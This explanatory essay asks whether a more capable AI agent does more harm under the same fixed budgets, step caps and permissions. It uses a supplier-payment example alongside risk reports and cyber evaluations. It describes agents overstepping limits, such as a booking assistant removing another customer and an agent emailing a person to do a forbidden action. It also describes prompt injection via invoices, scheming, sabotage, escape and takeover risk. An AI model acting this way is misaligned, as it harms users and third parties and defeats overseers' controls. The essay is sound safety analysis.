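# How much harm a more capable AI agent can do within the same fixed limits

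## Limits on AI agents and how they are set

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to choose and carry out actions such as searching a database, editing a file, sending an email or paying a bill. Organisations run agents under limits, such as a cap on spending or computing time, a maximum number of actions, or a list of accounts the agent may use. They usually judge those limits adequate because the agents they tested did little harm under them. A developer can later replace the model with a stronger one without changing the limits. Whether the harm stays small depends on why it was small during testing.

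### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". A tool is a function that the model can call. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 public tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Stein estimated from downloads that tools that change things rose from 27% to 65% of all tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

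An AI agent runs in a loop. The model receives a task and writes a request to call a tool. Ordinary software around the model executes the call and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next call. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools or the surrounding software ends the run. A step is one action by the agent, usually one tool call. Because the calls pass through the surrounding software, that software can count them, add up their cost and refuse some of them, regardless of what the model writes.

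Developers set limits on agents in different units, including turns and steps. Anthropic's documentation describes an agent that fixes a login fault in four turns. In the third turn, the agent edits a file and re-runs the tests, which takes two tool calls and so counts as two steps. The fourth turn is a closing message with no tool call. A cap of two turns would have ended the run before the edit. Because one turn can hold several actions, a cap of ten turns may let an agent do much more than a cap of ten steps.

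### Three kinds of limit

Here, a limit is a rule that something outside the agent enforces. An instruction not to spend too much does not count, because the model may fail to follow it.

Some limits apply to what the agent consumes. A budget caps tokens, computing cost or clock time. Tokens are the fragments of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, that a model reads and writes. The sample configuration in Docker's *Budget*, a documentation page for software that runs agents, stops a run at 50 cents, 100,000 tokens or ten minutes, whichever comes first. All three settings are optional, and a run has no budget unless the developer declares one. Similarly, a step count limits how many actions the agent takes, whatever they are. The developer toolkit described in AI SDK's *Loop Control* ends a run after 20 steps unless the developer chooses another rule.

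A permission set limits what the agent may do. It lists the tools, accounts, data and operations available to the agent, and it can set conditions on each, such as a maximum amount per payment.

The last kind of limit, an outcome cap, restricts the result itself. For example, it can limit the total money that leaves an account in a day, regardless of how many payments are made or who orders them.

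An invented example shows how these fit together. A company gives an agent the job of paying its suppliers, under these rules:

- The agent may make at most 50 payments per task.
- No payment may exceed $1,000.
- The agent may read invoices and send email.

The first rule is a step count for one kind of action, and the other two are part of the permission set. The company has set no outcome cap. Its rules limit the size of each payment but not the total for the task, the day or the account.

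### What developers do in practice

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM about the risks of the agents they were building. Each developer chose one risk that their team had tried to reduce and drew a diagram of its causes, its consequences and the controls against both. Eight of the 35 described limiting which tools the agent could reach or how it could use them. Nine described access control over data and tools, seven had a person confirm or revise the agent's actions, and five gave the agent an easier goal. Three described timeouts, which stop work that runs past its expected time or budget.

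These counts record how many developers raised a measure while discussing a single risk, not how many agents used it. A developer worried about leaked customer data had little reason to bring up timeouts, so although only three in 35 mentioned a time limit, the other 32 agents may also have had one. All the developers worked for one company and had experience with such risks, so they may be more careful than most. The interviews are better evidence of how developers reason. Twelve described a trade-off between reducing risk and keeping the agent useful; one said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Ten had trouble assessing the risks, often because they lacked realistic test cases. Another developer said of rules for the agent that "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints".

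Step limits look more common in a wider sample. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. Among the 60 agents with an answer about step counts, 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five. A whole run could be longer, since these figures count only the steps between one human intervention and the next. The teams said they limited steps because the problems were complex, the model's planning was unpredictable and responses had to be quick. They also restricted permissions. One team's agent for diagnosing faults could write bug reports for engineers but could not change the live system, and another team gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it.

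None of those reasons for a step limit concerns the worst thing an agent might do. The practitioners Pan and colleagues interviewed said that for now they put quality and correctness ahead of security, and that they relied on design choices such as read-only access for security. In many deployments, then, the limits that keep an agent reliable are probably also the ones that keep it safe.

Official advice gives more weight to permissions. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced the release of *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance from agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In it, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call for strict adherence to least privilege, the principle that an agent should hold only the permissions its approved tasks require. In their hypothetical example, an organisation grants a procurement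 agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions "only at initial deployment". An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert.

When GPT-4 was OpenAI's current model, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at the company proposed similar measures in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. They suggested that a person approve large irreversible payments, that deployers bar some actions entirely, and that agents "time out" at intervals until a person reauthorises them.

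### Calibration and its hidden assumption

The joint guidance also recommends that organisations start an agent with narrow access and widen it in phases, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce it. This is a form of calibration, which means choosing a limit based on how agents behaved under it in tests. The developer sets a provisional limit, runs the agent on sample tasks, looks at the worst that happened, and keeps, tightens or loosens the limit. The five IBM developers who gave their agents easier goals did something similar by fitting the task to what the underlying model could handle.

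Suppose the company that pays suppliers does the same. It tests its agent running on an older model, and the worst loss in any test is $1,000, equal to one full-size payment that should not have gone out. The company accepts that risk and adopts the limits.

Let H(A, L) be the harm that agent A does under limit L. The company has measured H(old model, L) and found it tolerable. If it later installs a newer model and keeps L, the harm becomes H(new model, L), which it has not measured. The old measurement is a good guide to the new harm only if the new model resembles the old one in whatever respect kept the harm down. This assumption is easy to overlook because L, the part the company controls and can inspect, has not changed. The company also has not measured the limit's harm ceiling, which is the most harm that any agent could do within L.

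The company learns nothing about the newer model by running more tests on the older one. If the older model ran 300 test tasks and none lost more than $1,000, a standard statistical rule of thumb puts the rate of larger losses below about 1%, with 95% confidence, provided that later tasks resemble the test tasks. With 3,000 such tests, the bound falls to about 0.1%, but both bounds apply only to the older model.

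Pan and colleagues found that prompts, surrounding software and evaluations become fitted to a particular model's behaviour, so a newer model can break a working agent. Some teams therefore kept an old model running alongside its replacement. These failures made agents less useful and were not cases of harm, but they are some evidence that an agent's behaviour can change with its model under an unchanged set-up. Teams could check for this by repeating the old test on the new model, but 75% of those in the case studies had no benchmark set (a fixed collection of tasks with expected answers) and relied on user feedback, live monitoring and comparisons between versions in use.

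Shavit and colleagues warned early on that hard-coded restrictions may become less effective as AI systems get better at pursuing goals independently. In their example, an agent is not allowed to take some action but, like the supplier-paying agent, is allowed to send email, so it persuades a person to take the action for it.

### Why a tested agent did little harm

The older model may have lost only $1,000 because it was unable to lose more, or because it never tried to do anything worse. Capability is what an agent can achieve when it tries, and propensity is how often it tries to do something harmful or unauthorized. Stein writes that the underlying model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, while the available tools determine whether that tendency turns into harmful actions. Stein's account also needs capability, because two agents with the same tools and tendency can still differ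 in how much they manage to do.

A record of losses does not separate an agent's capability to cause harm from its propensity to do so. An agent that would divert money but cannot work out how gets the same clean test result as one that could but never tries. The difference matters when a stronger model replaces the old one, because any safety that came from the old model's incompetence shrinks. Propensity could rise or fall, depending on how the developer trained the new model. It is also hard to measure because agents may behave differently during an evaluation, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out.

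Tests on everyday tasks mostly turn up accidental harm, meaning harm that nobody, including the agent, intended. For example, an agent might misread an invoice or pay it twice. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake and finds that it has bought an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Better models should make fewer mistakes like these, so upgrading the model under the same limits makes the agent safer in this respect. The improvement is not automatic, however, as shown by the broken workflows that Pan and colleagues describe.

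Directed harm occurs when the agent acts towards a harmful aim. The aim may come from a hostile user, such as an employee who tells the payments agent to pay a company he secretly owns. An outsider may also plant instructions in text the agent will read, such as hidden text in an invoice, which security researchers call prompt injection. Or the agent may pursue a wrong goal of its own, for example by treating an empty invoice queue as its only goal and paying disputed bills to clear it. In all these cases, a more capable agent does the company more harm because it gets further towards its aim.

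Real cases are not always easy to classify. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented in August on a news report about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also took another customer off a waiting list, which it could not undo. Its user had approved none of this and presumably meant no harm, so from the user's side it was an accident. But removing the other customer helped get the user what he or she had asked for, unlike a slip such as misreading an invoice, and a less able assistant might not have found a way to do it. The Directorate treated the incident as an example of goal misalignment, which seems the right classification for judging limits.

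The company that uses an agent to pay suppliers plans to install a stronger model under the same limits: 50 payments per task, a $1,000 maximum, and permission to read invoices and send email. The worst loss on record is still $1,000. The limits may have helped keep losses that low, but the only reason may equally be that the older model lacked the skill to do worse or never had occasion to try. So it is unclear what, if anything, the company can infer from that figure about the stronger model.

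## The worst harm a limit permits and the harm a given agent reaches

Under the rules of the company that pays suppliers, an agent can send 50 payments of $1,000 each to the wrong people in one task. That $50,000 loss is much larger than the $1,000 seen in the company's tests. The $50,000 figure depends only on the rules, so it is the same for any model, while the $1,000 comes from one model in one set of tests.

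### Harm ceiling and harm reached

A policy is a complete rule for choosing the next action from everything the agent has seen so far. Every agent follows some policy, and a limit L forbids some policies and permits the rest. Let E[harm | π] be the average harm that policy π would cause over many runs in the same setting. The harm ceiling of L is the supremum of that average over all policies that obey L:

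C(L) = sup E[harm | π], over every policy π that obeys L

The supremum is the smallest number that none of these averages exceeds. When the agent has a finite number of steps and options, the supremum is the largest average.

The harm reached is the same average for a single policy, the one that agent A follows when it acts towards a harmful aim. Call that policy π_A:

R(A, L) = E[harm | π_A]

Replacing the model leaves C(L) unchanged, because C(L) covers every policy that obeys the limit, including policies that no existing system could work out. It can change R(A, L), because agents differ in which harmful plans they can find and carry out. R(A, L) can never exceed C(L), since π_A is one of the policies that obey the limit.

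For the company's money, the ceiling is $50,000 per task, and the daily ceiling is that sum times the number of tasks the company runs. The permission to send email has no ceiling in dollars, because the damage depends on what the recipients do, and the company's rules don't cover the recipients. The agent could, for example, send a supplier's prices to a competitor or ask a colleague to approve a payment far above $1,000. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a severity scale that doesn't measure harm in dollars. It grades an agent's action by whether the environment offers a way to undo it, whether it affects anyone besides the user, and whether it gives someone else lasting access. On that scale a leaked price list is worse than a draft that the user can discard, but the scale ranks harms without setting an upper bound on them.

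Security researchers call a similar idea the blast radius. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on agent security, describes methods that define it as everything an account can reach through its permissions. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, turns this into a formula. Software outside the model assigns each resource a blast value between 0 and 1 and deducts from an allowance as the agent works. The maximal blast radius is the set of resources that the agent may use and whose values fit within the remaining allowance. The formula includes nothing about the model, but it is only as good as the values assigned during setup. Muruaga also points out that permissions combine. An agent that may read confidential documents and send external email can leak the documents, even though each action is allowed separately. A company that checks its permissions one at a time will therefore underestimate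 the worst harm they permit.

Loosening a limit can never lower the worst harm it permits, because every policy that obeyed the old limit also obeys the new one. But giving a weak agent more options can reduce the harm it reaches. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to selected partners in April 2026, reports a test in which models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better after the testers removed the two most exploitable bugs. After reading a few transcripts, the testers suspected that Sonnet had correctly picked out those two bugs but could not turn either into a working attack, and that without them it explored the others more thoroughly.

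Calibration does not measure the ceiling at all, and it measures the harm reached only in part. Let p be the agent's propensity, expressed as the share of tasks in which it acts towards a harmful aim. Let D(A, L) be the average accidental harm in the other tasks. The average harm per task is then

H(A, L) = p × R(A, L) + (1 − p) × D(A, L)

In tests on everyday invoices, p is close to zero, so the results mostly reflect D. To learn about R, the company would have to test the agent with a harmful aim, for example by having an employee play the dishonest insider.

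Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Mythos Preview, similarly makes separate estimates for whether a model attempts a harmful action and whether the attempt succeeds, since harm requires both. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), by the US Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee, adapts a formula that banks use for bad loans, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by the blast radius. In those terms, a fixed limit can cap the blast radius while a stronger model makes the harm within it more severe.

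Muruaga's experiments test a limit without relying on the model's behaviour. Ordinary tests of prompt injection plant a malicious instruction and check whether the model follows it. Muruaga instead inserted the harmful tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the injection had already worked. On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection attacks, between 75% and 100% of attempts to steal data succeeded without Muruaga's controls and none succeeded with them. A test like this comes closer to the worst harm a limit permits than a record of everyday losses does. It still gives only a lower bound, because it tries only the attacks on the list and a capable agent may find others.

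### Why a stronger agent could do more harm

The case for expecting more harm from a stronger agent under the same limit rests on three premises:

1. The limit leaves a gap, meaning that the older agent reaches less harm than the ceiling allows.
2. The stronger agent can do everything the older one can, and more.
3. The stronger agent sometimes acts towards a harmful aim.

It follows that the stronger agent could do at least as much harm under L as the older one, and possibly more. The "at least" comes from the second premise alone. If the stronger agent can carry out every policy the older one can, the worst policy available to it is at least as bad. It may also be able to do something worse, because there is a gap between the harm the older agent could do and the worst that L permits, and the harmful aim makes it likely that the stronger agent will sometimes do so.

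Under some limits, even the weakest agent can do the worst harm the limit permits. If an agent can only spend a prepaid card holding $10, even the weakest agent can waste the full $10, and greater capability doesn't increase the loss. Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion about affordances, the actions that a system makes available to an agent. In their model, removing a catastrophic affordance protects against every future level of capability, whereas detection has to improve each time attackers do. The result assumes that the action is no longer possible, and a capable agent may find another way to achieve the same outcome.

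The supplier-paying agent's limits permit a loss of $50,000, which is $49,000 more than the tests showed, but closing that gap might not take much skill. Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice, and the older model obeys it by sending 50 payments of $1,000 to the fraudster's account. The older agent could then lose the full $50,000, and the tests showed only $1,000 because nobody attacked it. A stronger model would not increase the worst loss through payments, but it could do much more harm through email, because choosing the right colleague and writing a convincing request both take skill.

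The premise that a stronger agent can do everything a weaker one can is a fair approximation, but models do not improve evenly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that the model is safe partly because it is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low risk. But a model can match another overall and still be better at one skill. The company should care about the skills that do damage under its own limits, such as deceiving people by email, and the argument fails for any pair of models in which the newer one is worse at those skills. The premise also concerns what an agent can do, not what it does by default, so the broken workflows that Pan and colleagues describe do not count against it if a revised prompt would restore the old performance.

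For harmful aims, the argument requires only that p is above zero. Hostile users and prompt injection supply such aims from outside, however well developers train the model. Harmful aims can also arise when no one is hostile. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a customer-retention agent that is assigned to reduce cancellations, discovers that aggressive, guilt-inducing messages work, and escalates to harassment. A more capable agent would probably discover this sooner.

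Evidence from real incidents is harder to interpret. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) looked through publicly reported cases for AI systems that covertly pursued goals their users did not share. The more severe harms, including database deletions, were difficult to attribute to scheming, because the systems may have misread an instruction or failed to foresee the consequences. If most of the worst incidents so far were accidents, they are weak evidence about deliberate harm, and better models might avoid some of them. But *Scheming in the wild* also warns against treating the current level of harm as a stable baseline, since people are giving agents access to more important systems.

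In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) question whether capable models will pursue harmful aims consistently. They gave models the same task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split the errors into bias, the tendency to go wrong in the same way each time, and variance, the tendency to go wrong in different ways. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the tasks ranged from science questions to repairing software. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. The researchers therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

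This weakens the case for one source of harmful aims, a wrong goal that a model carries from task to task, but it has less bearing on the others. The measure compares separate runs, so an agent that competently pursued a different wrong goal in each run would still count as incoherent. An attacker's instruction gives every run the same aim.

### Whether better behaviour makes up for greater capability

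The discussion so far has covered the harm a stronger agent could do, but the company's losses depend on what its agent actually does. If better models make fewer mistakes and rarely act towards harmful aims, replacing the old model could reduce total harm even though the worst possible harm increases. This is a serious objection, and there is evidence for it.

*SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where the hazard appeared on the screen but not in the user's request. Configurations that acted without first reasoning in writing carried out the harm in 70.9% to 91.6% of these tasks, while those that reasoned first did so in 17.5% to 51.9%. The agents completed over 90% of matched harmless tasks, so they were not avoiding harm by refusing to work. Some proprietary models did harm far less often still, but they left much of the harmless work undone.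 Anthropic likewise reported in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models made fewer errors overall.

Some invented figures show what the objection requires. The older agent acts towards a harmful aim in one task in 1,000 and does $5,000 of harm when it does. That averages $5 per task, and accidents add another $20, for a total of about $25. The newer agent does $50,000 of harm when it acts towards a harmful aim, but its accidents average only $2 per task. If it acts towards such an aim in one task in 10,000, its total is about $7 per task. At one task in 2,000, the total is about $27, slightly more than the older agent's. With these figures, the newer agent has to act towards harmful aims less than half as often as the older one to do less harm on average.

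The company would struggle to tell which case it was in. In 300 tests, it has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one aimed failure if the rate is one in 1,000, and about a 3% chance if the rate is one in 10,000. The better the agent behaves, the less the company can learn from testing about the harm the agent does when something goes wrong. The company may also care less about the two averages than about the cost of one bad task, which has risen from $5,000 to $50,000, because a firm that could absorb the smaller loss might not survive the larger one.

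Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date, meaning the one that best follows the goals its developers intended, but also says it probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. It compares the model to an experienced mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the experienced guide for more dangerous climbs. The comparison partly depends on the more capable agent having looser limits, but two of Anthropic's reasons would apply even under the same limits. A more capable model does more harm when it acts on a bad intention or a dangerous misunderstanding, and it often works in ways that users find harder to follow and so harder to check.

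In its risk report, Anthropic put the overall risk from Mythos Preview at "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, it called the alignment risk very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. By September, when it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic was citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. These are one company's judgments of its own products, and users often gave these models wider access as well.

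Ryan Greenblatt separates the causes more fully in Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, a post from a research group that works on AI safety. He gives three reasons:

- More capable AIs are more likely to be egregiously misaligned, which he defines as strategically deceiving and working against their developers. Models that can reason in ways humans cannot read are more likely to become misaligned without anyone noticing, and he expects this ability to grow.
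- People will use more capable AIs more often, give them greater affordances and check their work less.
- More capable AIs can more easily cause problems or gain power, whether by sabotaging work they have been given or by escaping their developers' control.

If the limits stay fixed, the first and last reasons apply in full. The first implies that p increases, which contradicts the hope that stronger agents will behave better. The evidence on this conflicts. The reason about wider use mostly describes people changing the limits, so most of it doesn't apply here. It still applies in part when a limit is set per task, as the supplier company's is. If the new model works well enough that the company gives it ten times as many tasks, the worst harm the limit permits in a day rises tenfold, though no rule has changed.

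Greenblatt also offers rough numbers for a developer that makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. He guesses that AIs able to triple the pace of AI research would pose risks about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI taking over from humans. His guess rises to 5% for AIs that multiply the pace by ten, and to 25% for AIs just able to automate the research fully. He calls these numbers very uncertain, and they assume that affordances grow along with capability, so they can't be used to estimate how much risk would rise under fixed limits. He expects egregious misalignment to become plausible well before the overall risk is high. If he is right, a limit could look adequate for some time after agents began to work against it, because they would not yet be capable enough to do much harm.

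### Measuring selection in bits

The argument implies that a more capable agent could do at least as much harm as a less capable one, but not how much more. One way to study the difference is to treat the agent as searching among the action sequences its limit permits. A more capable agent can pick out rarer sequences.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure of this in *Measuring Optimization Power*, an essay from 2008. Rank the possible outcomes by how well they serve a given aim, and find the share that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. The smaller the share, the more the agent has optimized. Taking the logarithm turns the share into bits:

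bits = −log2(share of outcomes at least as good)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, gives the example of achieving the second-best outcome out of eight. Two of the eight outcomes are at least that good, so the share is 1/4, or 2 bits. Each further bit halves the share, so a one-in-a-million result takes 19.9 bits. When the agent's aim is harmful, the "best" outcome is the most harmful one, and the bits measure how far the agent has narrowed the possibilities towards it.

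In an invented example, a limit allows an agent ten steps with eight options at each, so there are 8^10 = 2^30 possible sequences, or about 1.07 billion. A weak agent with a harmful aim finds a sequence that only just falls within the most harmful 1/2^4, or one in 16. A strong agent with the same aim finds one that only just falls within the most harmful 1/2^20, or about one in a million. The weak agent has used 4 bits of selection and the strong agent 20. Finding the single worst sequence would take 30 bits, the maximum the limit permits. Each extra step would raise that maximum by 3 bits.

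The measure has known problems. It requires a baseline, the spread of outcomes to expect without any optimizing, and *How to measure optimisation power* questions what a million random tries would mean. The illustration assumes that every sequence is equally likely by default, which is not true of a language model. A rare outcome can also be easy to reach. A reader commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first counts as far more optimization, although both are equally easy to press. The worst sequence for the supplier company may be like the first button. Fifty maximum payments to a fraudster are a tiny share of the possible payment sequences, but a weak agent can make them if told to. Bits are a better guide to the effect of capability when the agent has to find the harmful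 sequence on its own.

### Why the tail of the harm distribution matters

Bits depend only on how outcomes rank, so they don't measure how much worse the thousandth-worst sequence is than the ten-millionth. That difference depends on how harm is spread across the sequences, and above all on the tail, the small share of sequences that do the most harm.

The table compares two possible distributions of harm for the same illustration. In a normal distribution (the bell curve), extreme values become rare very quickly. In a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, doubling the level of harm only cuts the share of sequences above that level to a quarter of what it was.

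| | Bits of selection | Sequences at least as harmful | Harm if normal | Harm if Pareto with exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 4 | 67,108,864 | 1.5 standard deviations above the mean | 4 times the minimum |
| Strong agent | 20 | 1,024 | 4.8 standard deviations above the mean | 1,024 times the minimum |
| Ceiling | 30 | 1 | 6.0 standard deviations above the mean | 32,768 times the minimum |

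The Pareto values come from the share of sequences with harm above a level h, which is (minimum/h)^2. Setting this share equal to 2^−b for an agent that uses b bits gives h = minimum × 2^(b/2), so every two extra bits double the harm. For the normal distribution, harm grows roughly with the square root of the number of bits, so each extra bit adds less than the one before.

Suppose that the average sequence does $100 of harm under both the normal and the Pareto distribution, and that the normal distribution has a standard deviation of $100. The weak agent does about $253 of harm in the normal case and $200 in the Pareto case. A company that tested only this agent would find the two cases hard to tell apart, and might think the Pareto one slightly safer. The strong agent does about $576 of harm in the normal case and $51,200 in the Pareto case. The ceilings are about $701 in the normal case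 and $1.6 million in the Pareto case. A modest safety margin over the weak agent's loss would therefore cover any agent in the normal case, but even a hundredfold margin would not cover the strong agent in the Pareto case.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result about tails. The paper studies the rewards that AI systems earn in training, but the result holds for any quantity, including harm. It measures an agent's departure from baseline behaviour by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the quantity has a light tail under the baseline, a small departure can raise its average only slightly, but if the tail is heavy, meaning that it shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, an arbitrarily small departure can raise the average by any amount. The agent can do this by behaving normally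 almost all the time and very occasionally choosing something extreme.

Harm in the ten-step illustration is bounded because there is a worst sequence, but the same effect appears. The behaviour of an agent that chooses at random in 999 tasks out of 1,000 and picks the worst sequence in the remaining one differs from random choice by less than 0.02 bits. If harm is normally distributed, this agent's average harm is only 0.006 standard deviations higher than under random choice. If harm follows the Pareto distribution, its average harm is about 35 times the minimum, compared with 2 times for an agent that always chooses at random. A low propensity to pick the worst sequence therefore offers much less protection when the tail is heavy and the agent is capable enough to find that sequence.

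It is largely an open question whether the harm that AI agents can do has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues note that heavy tails are common in real-world quantities, but the scores they measured from two reward models (systems trained to rate text) mostly looked light-tailed. We can infer little from either observation about the harm done by an agent that pays bills and sends email.

Direct payments by the supplier company's agent are capped at $50,000 per task, so a stronger model can raise the worst loss by at most a factor of 50 from the $1,000 seen in tests. Email has no such cap. Most messages the agent could send would do no damage, but a few might expose every supplier's bank details or persuade a director to approve a very large transfer. The distribution of harm from email therefore looks more like a heavy-tailed one, and if it is, capability matters far more for the email permission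 than for the payments.

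## What a fixed budget buys as agents improve

Testers can measure how much more a stronger agent achieves under an unchanged limit, at least when the limit is on what the agent consumes or how long it acts. Most of these measurements come from cybersecurity, where a tester tells the agent to break into a system and checks whether it succeeds. Because the tester supplies the harmful aim, the results are evidence about the harm reached, R(A, L), and not about the agent's propensity to attempt it, p.

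### The capability curve

An agent that fails a task with 100,000 tokens may complete it with a million. A capability curve plots an agent's success on a set of tasks against the budget it has for each. METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, describes every agent by such a curve, s(x), which is its score after using a budget of x. A single score describes the agent well enough if the curve is nearly flat, but means little without the budget if the curve rises steeply.

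A company that changes its model but keeps its budget needs to know how much the new model can do within that budget. *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, distinguishes three kinds of gain. A newer model may solve tasks that were too hard for older ones (reach), succeed more consistently (reliability), or use fewer tokens for the same task (efficiency).

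A simplified formula shows how the three combine. Let c_i be the number of tokens that agent A needs for task i, and r_i the chance that it succeeds when it has that many. Over N tasks with a budget of b tokens each, its average success is

S_A(b) = (1/N) × (the sum of r_i over all tasks with c_i ≤ b)

Reach makes r_i positive for tasks where it was zero, reliability raises r_i where it was already positive, and efficiency lowers c_i. The formula gives each task one fixed cost. This is roughly right, according to *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, which found that the number of tokens an agent uses before it succeeds at a given task varies little from run to run on a logarithmic scale.

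Suppose an agent inside a company's systems could attempt 100 different harmful tasks, with a budget of one million tokens for each. The old model has the skill for 40 of them, but only 20 of those fit within the budget, and it succeeds at those half the time. If it tries all 100, it completes ten on average. The new model needs half as many tokens per task, so five more of the 40 fit within the budget. It also has the skill for ten other tasks that fit within the budget but that the old model couldn't do. It succeeds at these 35 tasks 80% of the time, so it completes 28 on average.

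The company might respond by halving the budget, since the new model needs half the tokens. This would cancel the gain in efficiency but not the gains in reach and reliability. If five of the ten new tasks still fit within the smaller budget, the new model would complete 20 tasks, twice as many as the old one did with the full budget.

The evidence suggests that reach and reliability account for most of the gain. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They added earlier AISI data on ten models attempting cyber tasks. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two independent attempts solved it. Newer models had greater reach on all six sets of tasks and were more reliable on all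 but the medical one. They used fewer tokens on four of the six, with one of the largest reductions on the cyber tasks. Because the newer models also solved harder tasks, which may take more tokens, this comparison could hide some reductions, but the pattern was similar on tasks that every model could solve.

Agents improve on average, but not on every task. AISI reports, from work it has not yet published in full, that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Jorgensen and colleagues add that it is hard to predict which tasks a new model will unlock. So if an old model fails to cause a particular harm, the new model may still be able to.

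### Longer tasks under the same token budget

AISI has tracked what agents can do on a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. It gives models self-contained security problems, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and calculates each model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

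According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows almost sixfold in a year on the same budget. AISI made this estimate in February, after estimating a doubling time of eight months the previous November. Two later models exceeded both trends. With the same 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token cap.

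Both models did too well for AISI to measure their limits exactly. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and there are too few long tasks to show where either model would begin to fail. Only a little over a third of the task times come from timed attempts by experts, and the rest are estimates. The trend also rests on a small number of models, although leaving out any one of them moves the earlier doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The direction of the trend is much less uncertain than its rate. A budget that was enough for reliable work on 16-minute problems in September 2025 was enough for day-long ones by the following spring.

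On these cyber tasks, a small token budget still limits what an agent can do, and it also slows the improvement from one model to the next. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, horizons grew about 60% faster at the larger budget.

AISI concludes that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, but this may not hold elsewhere. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also finds that scores have risen at every budget and that models can make use of more tokens than before. However, it finds no consistent trend in how much each further token adds.

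Tests of agents that operate robots give some evidence from outside cybersecurity. In *OpenRUA* (2026), the success rate rose from 24% with Claude Sonnet 5 to 75% with Claude Fable 5.1, while the median attempt fell from 301 turns to 73. The cost per success fell from $93.30 to $11.20, even though Sonnet 5 is cheaper per token. The two models belong to different price classes, so the differences may not be due only to Fable being newer. The results still show that a cap chosen for one model can fit another badly. A cap of 100 turns would have cut short more than half of Sonnet's attempts and fewer than half of Fable's.

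### Where a token budget still stops agents

AISI also runs a larger exercise called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Larger budgets also helped on the shorter cyber tasks. Models solved about 8% of them only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million.

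The reason seems to be that longer tasks need more tokens even when an agent wastes none. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI took the fewest tokens any model had used to succeed and compared that number with the time a skilled person would take. Tasks that take people longer needed more tokens, though with a lot of scatter. A fixed budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first.

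How fast an agent's token use rises with the time a task takes people is unsettled, and it probably differs between fields. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of mathematical programming puzzles, found that the tokens GPT-5.4 used per correct answer grew with human solving time to the power 0.64, so the model needed about 4.4 times as many tokens for a puzzle that took people ten times as long. That fit leaves almost half of the variation unexplained, and it covers only puzzles that the model solved at least half the time.

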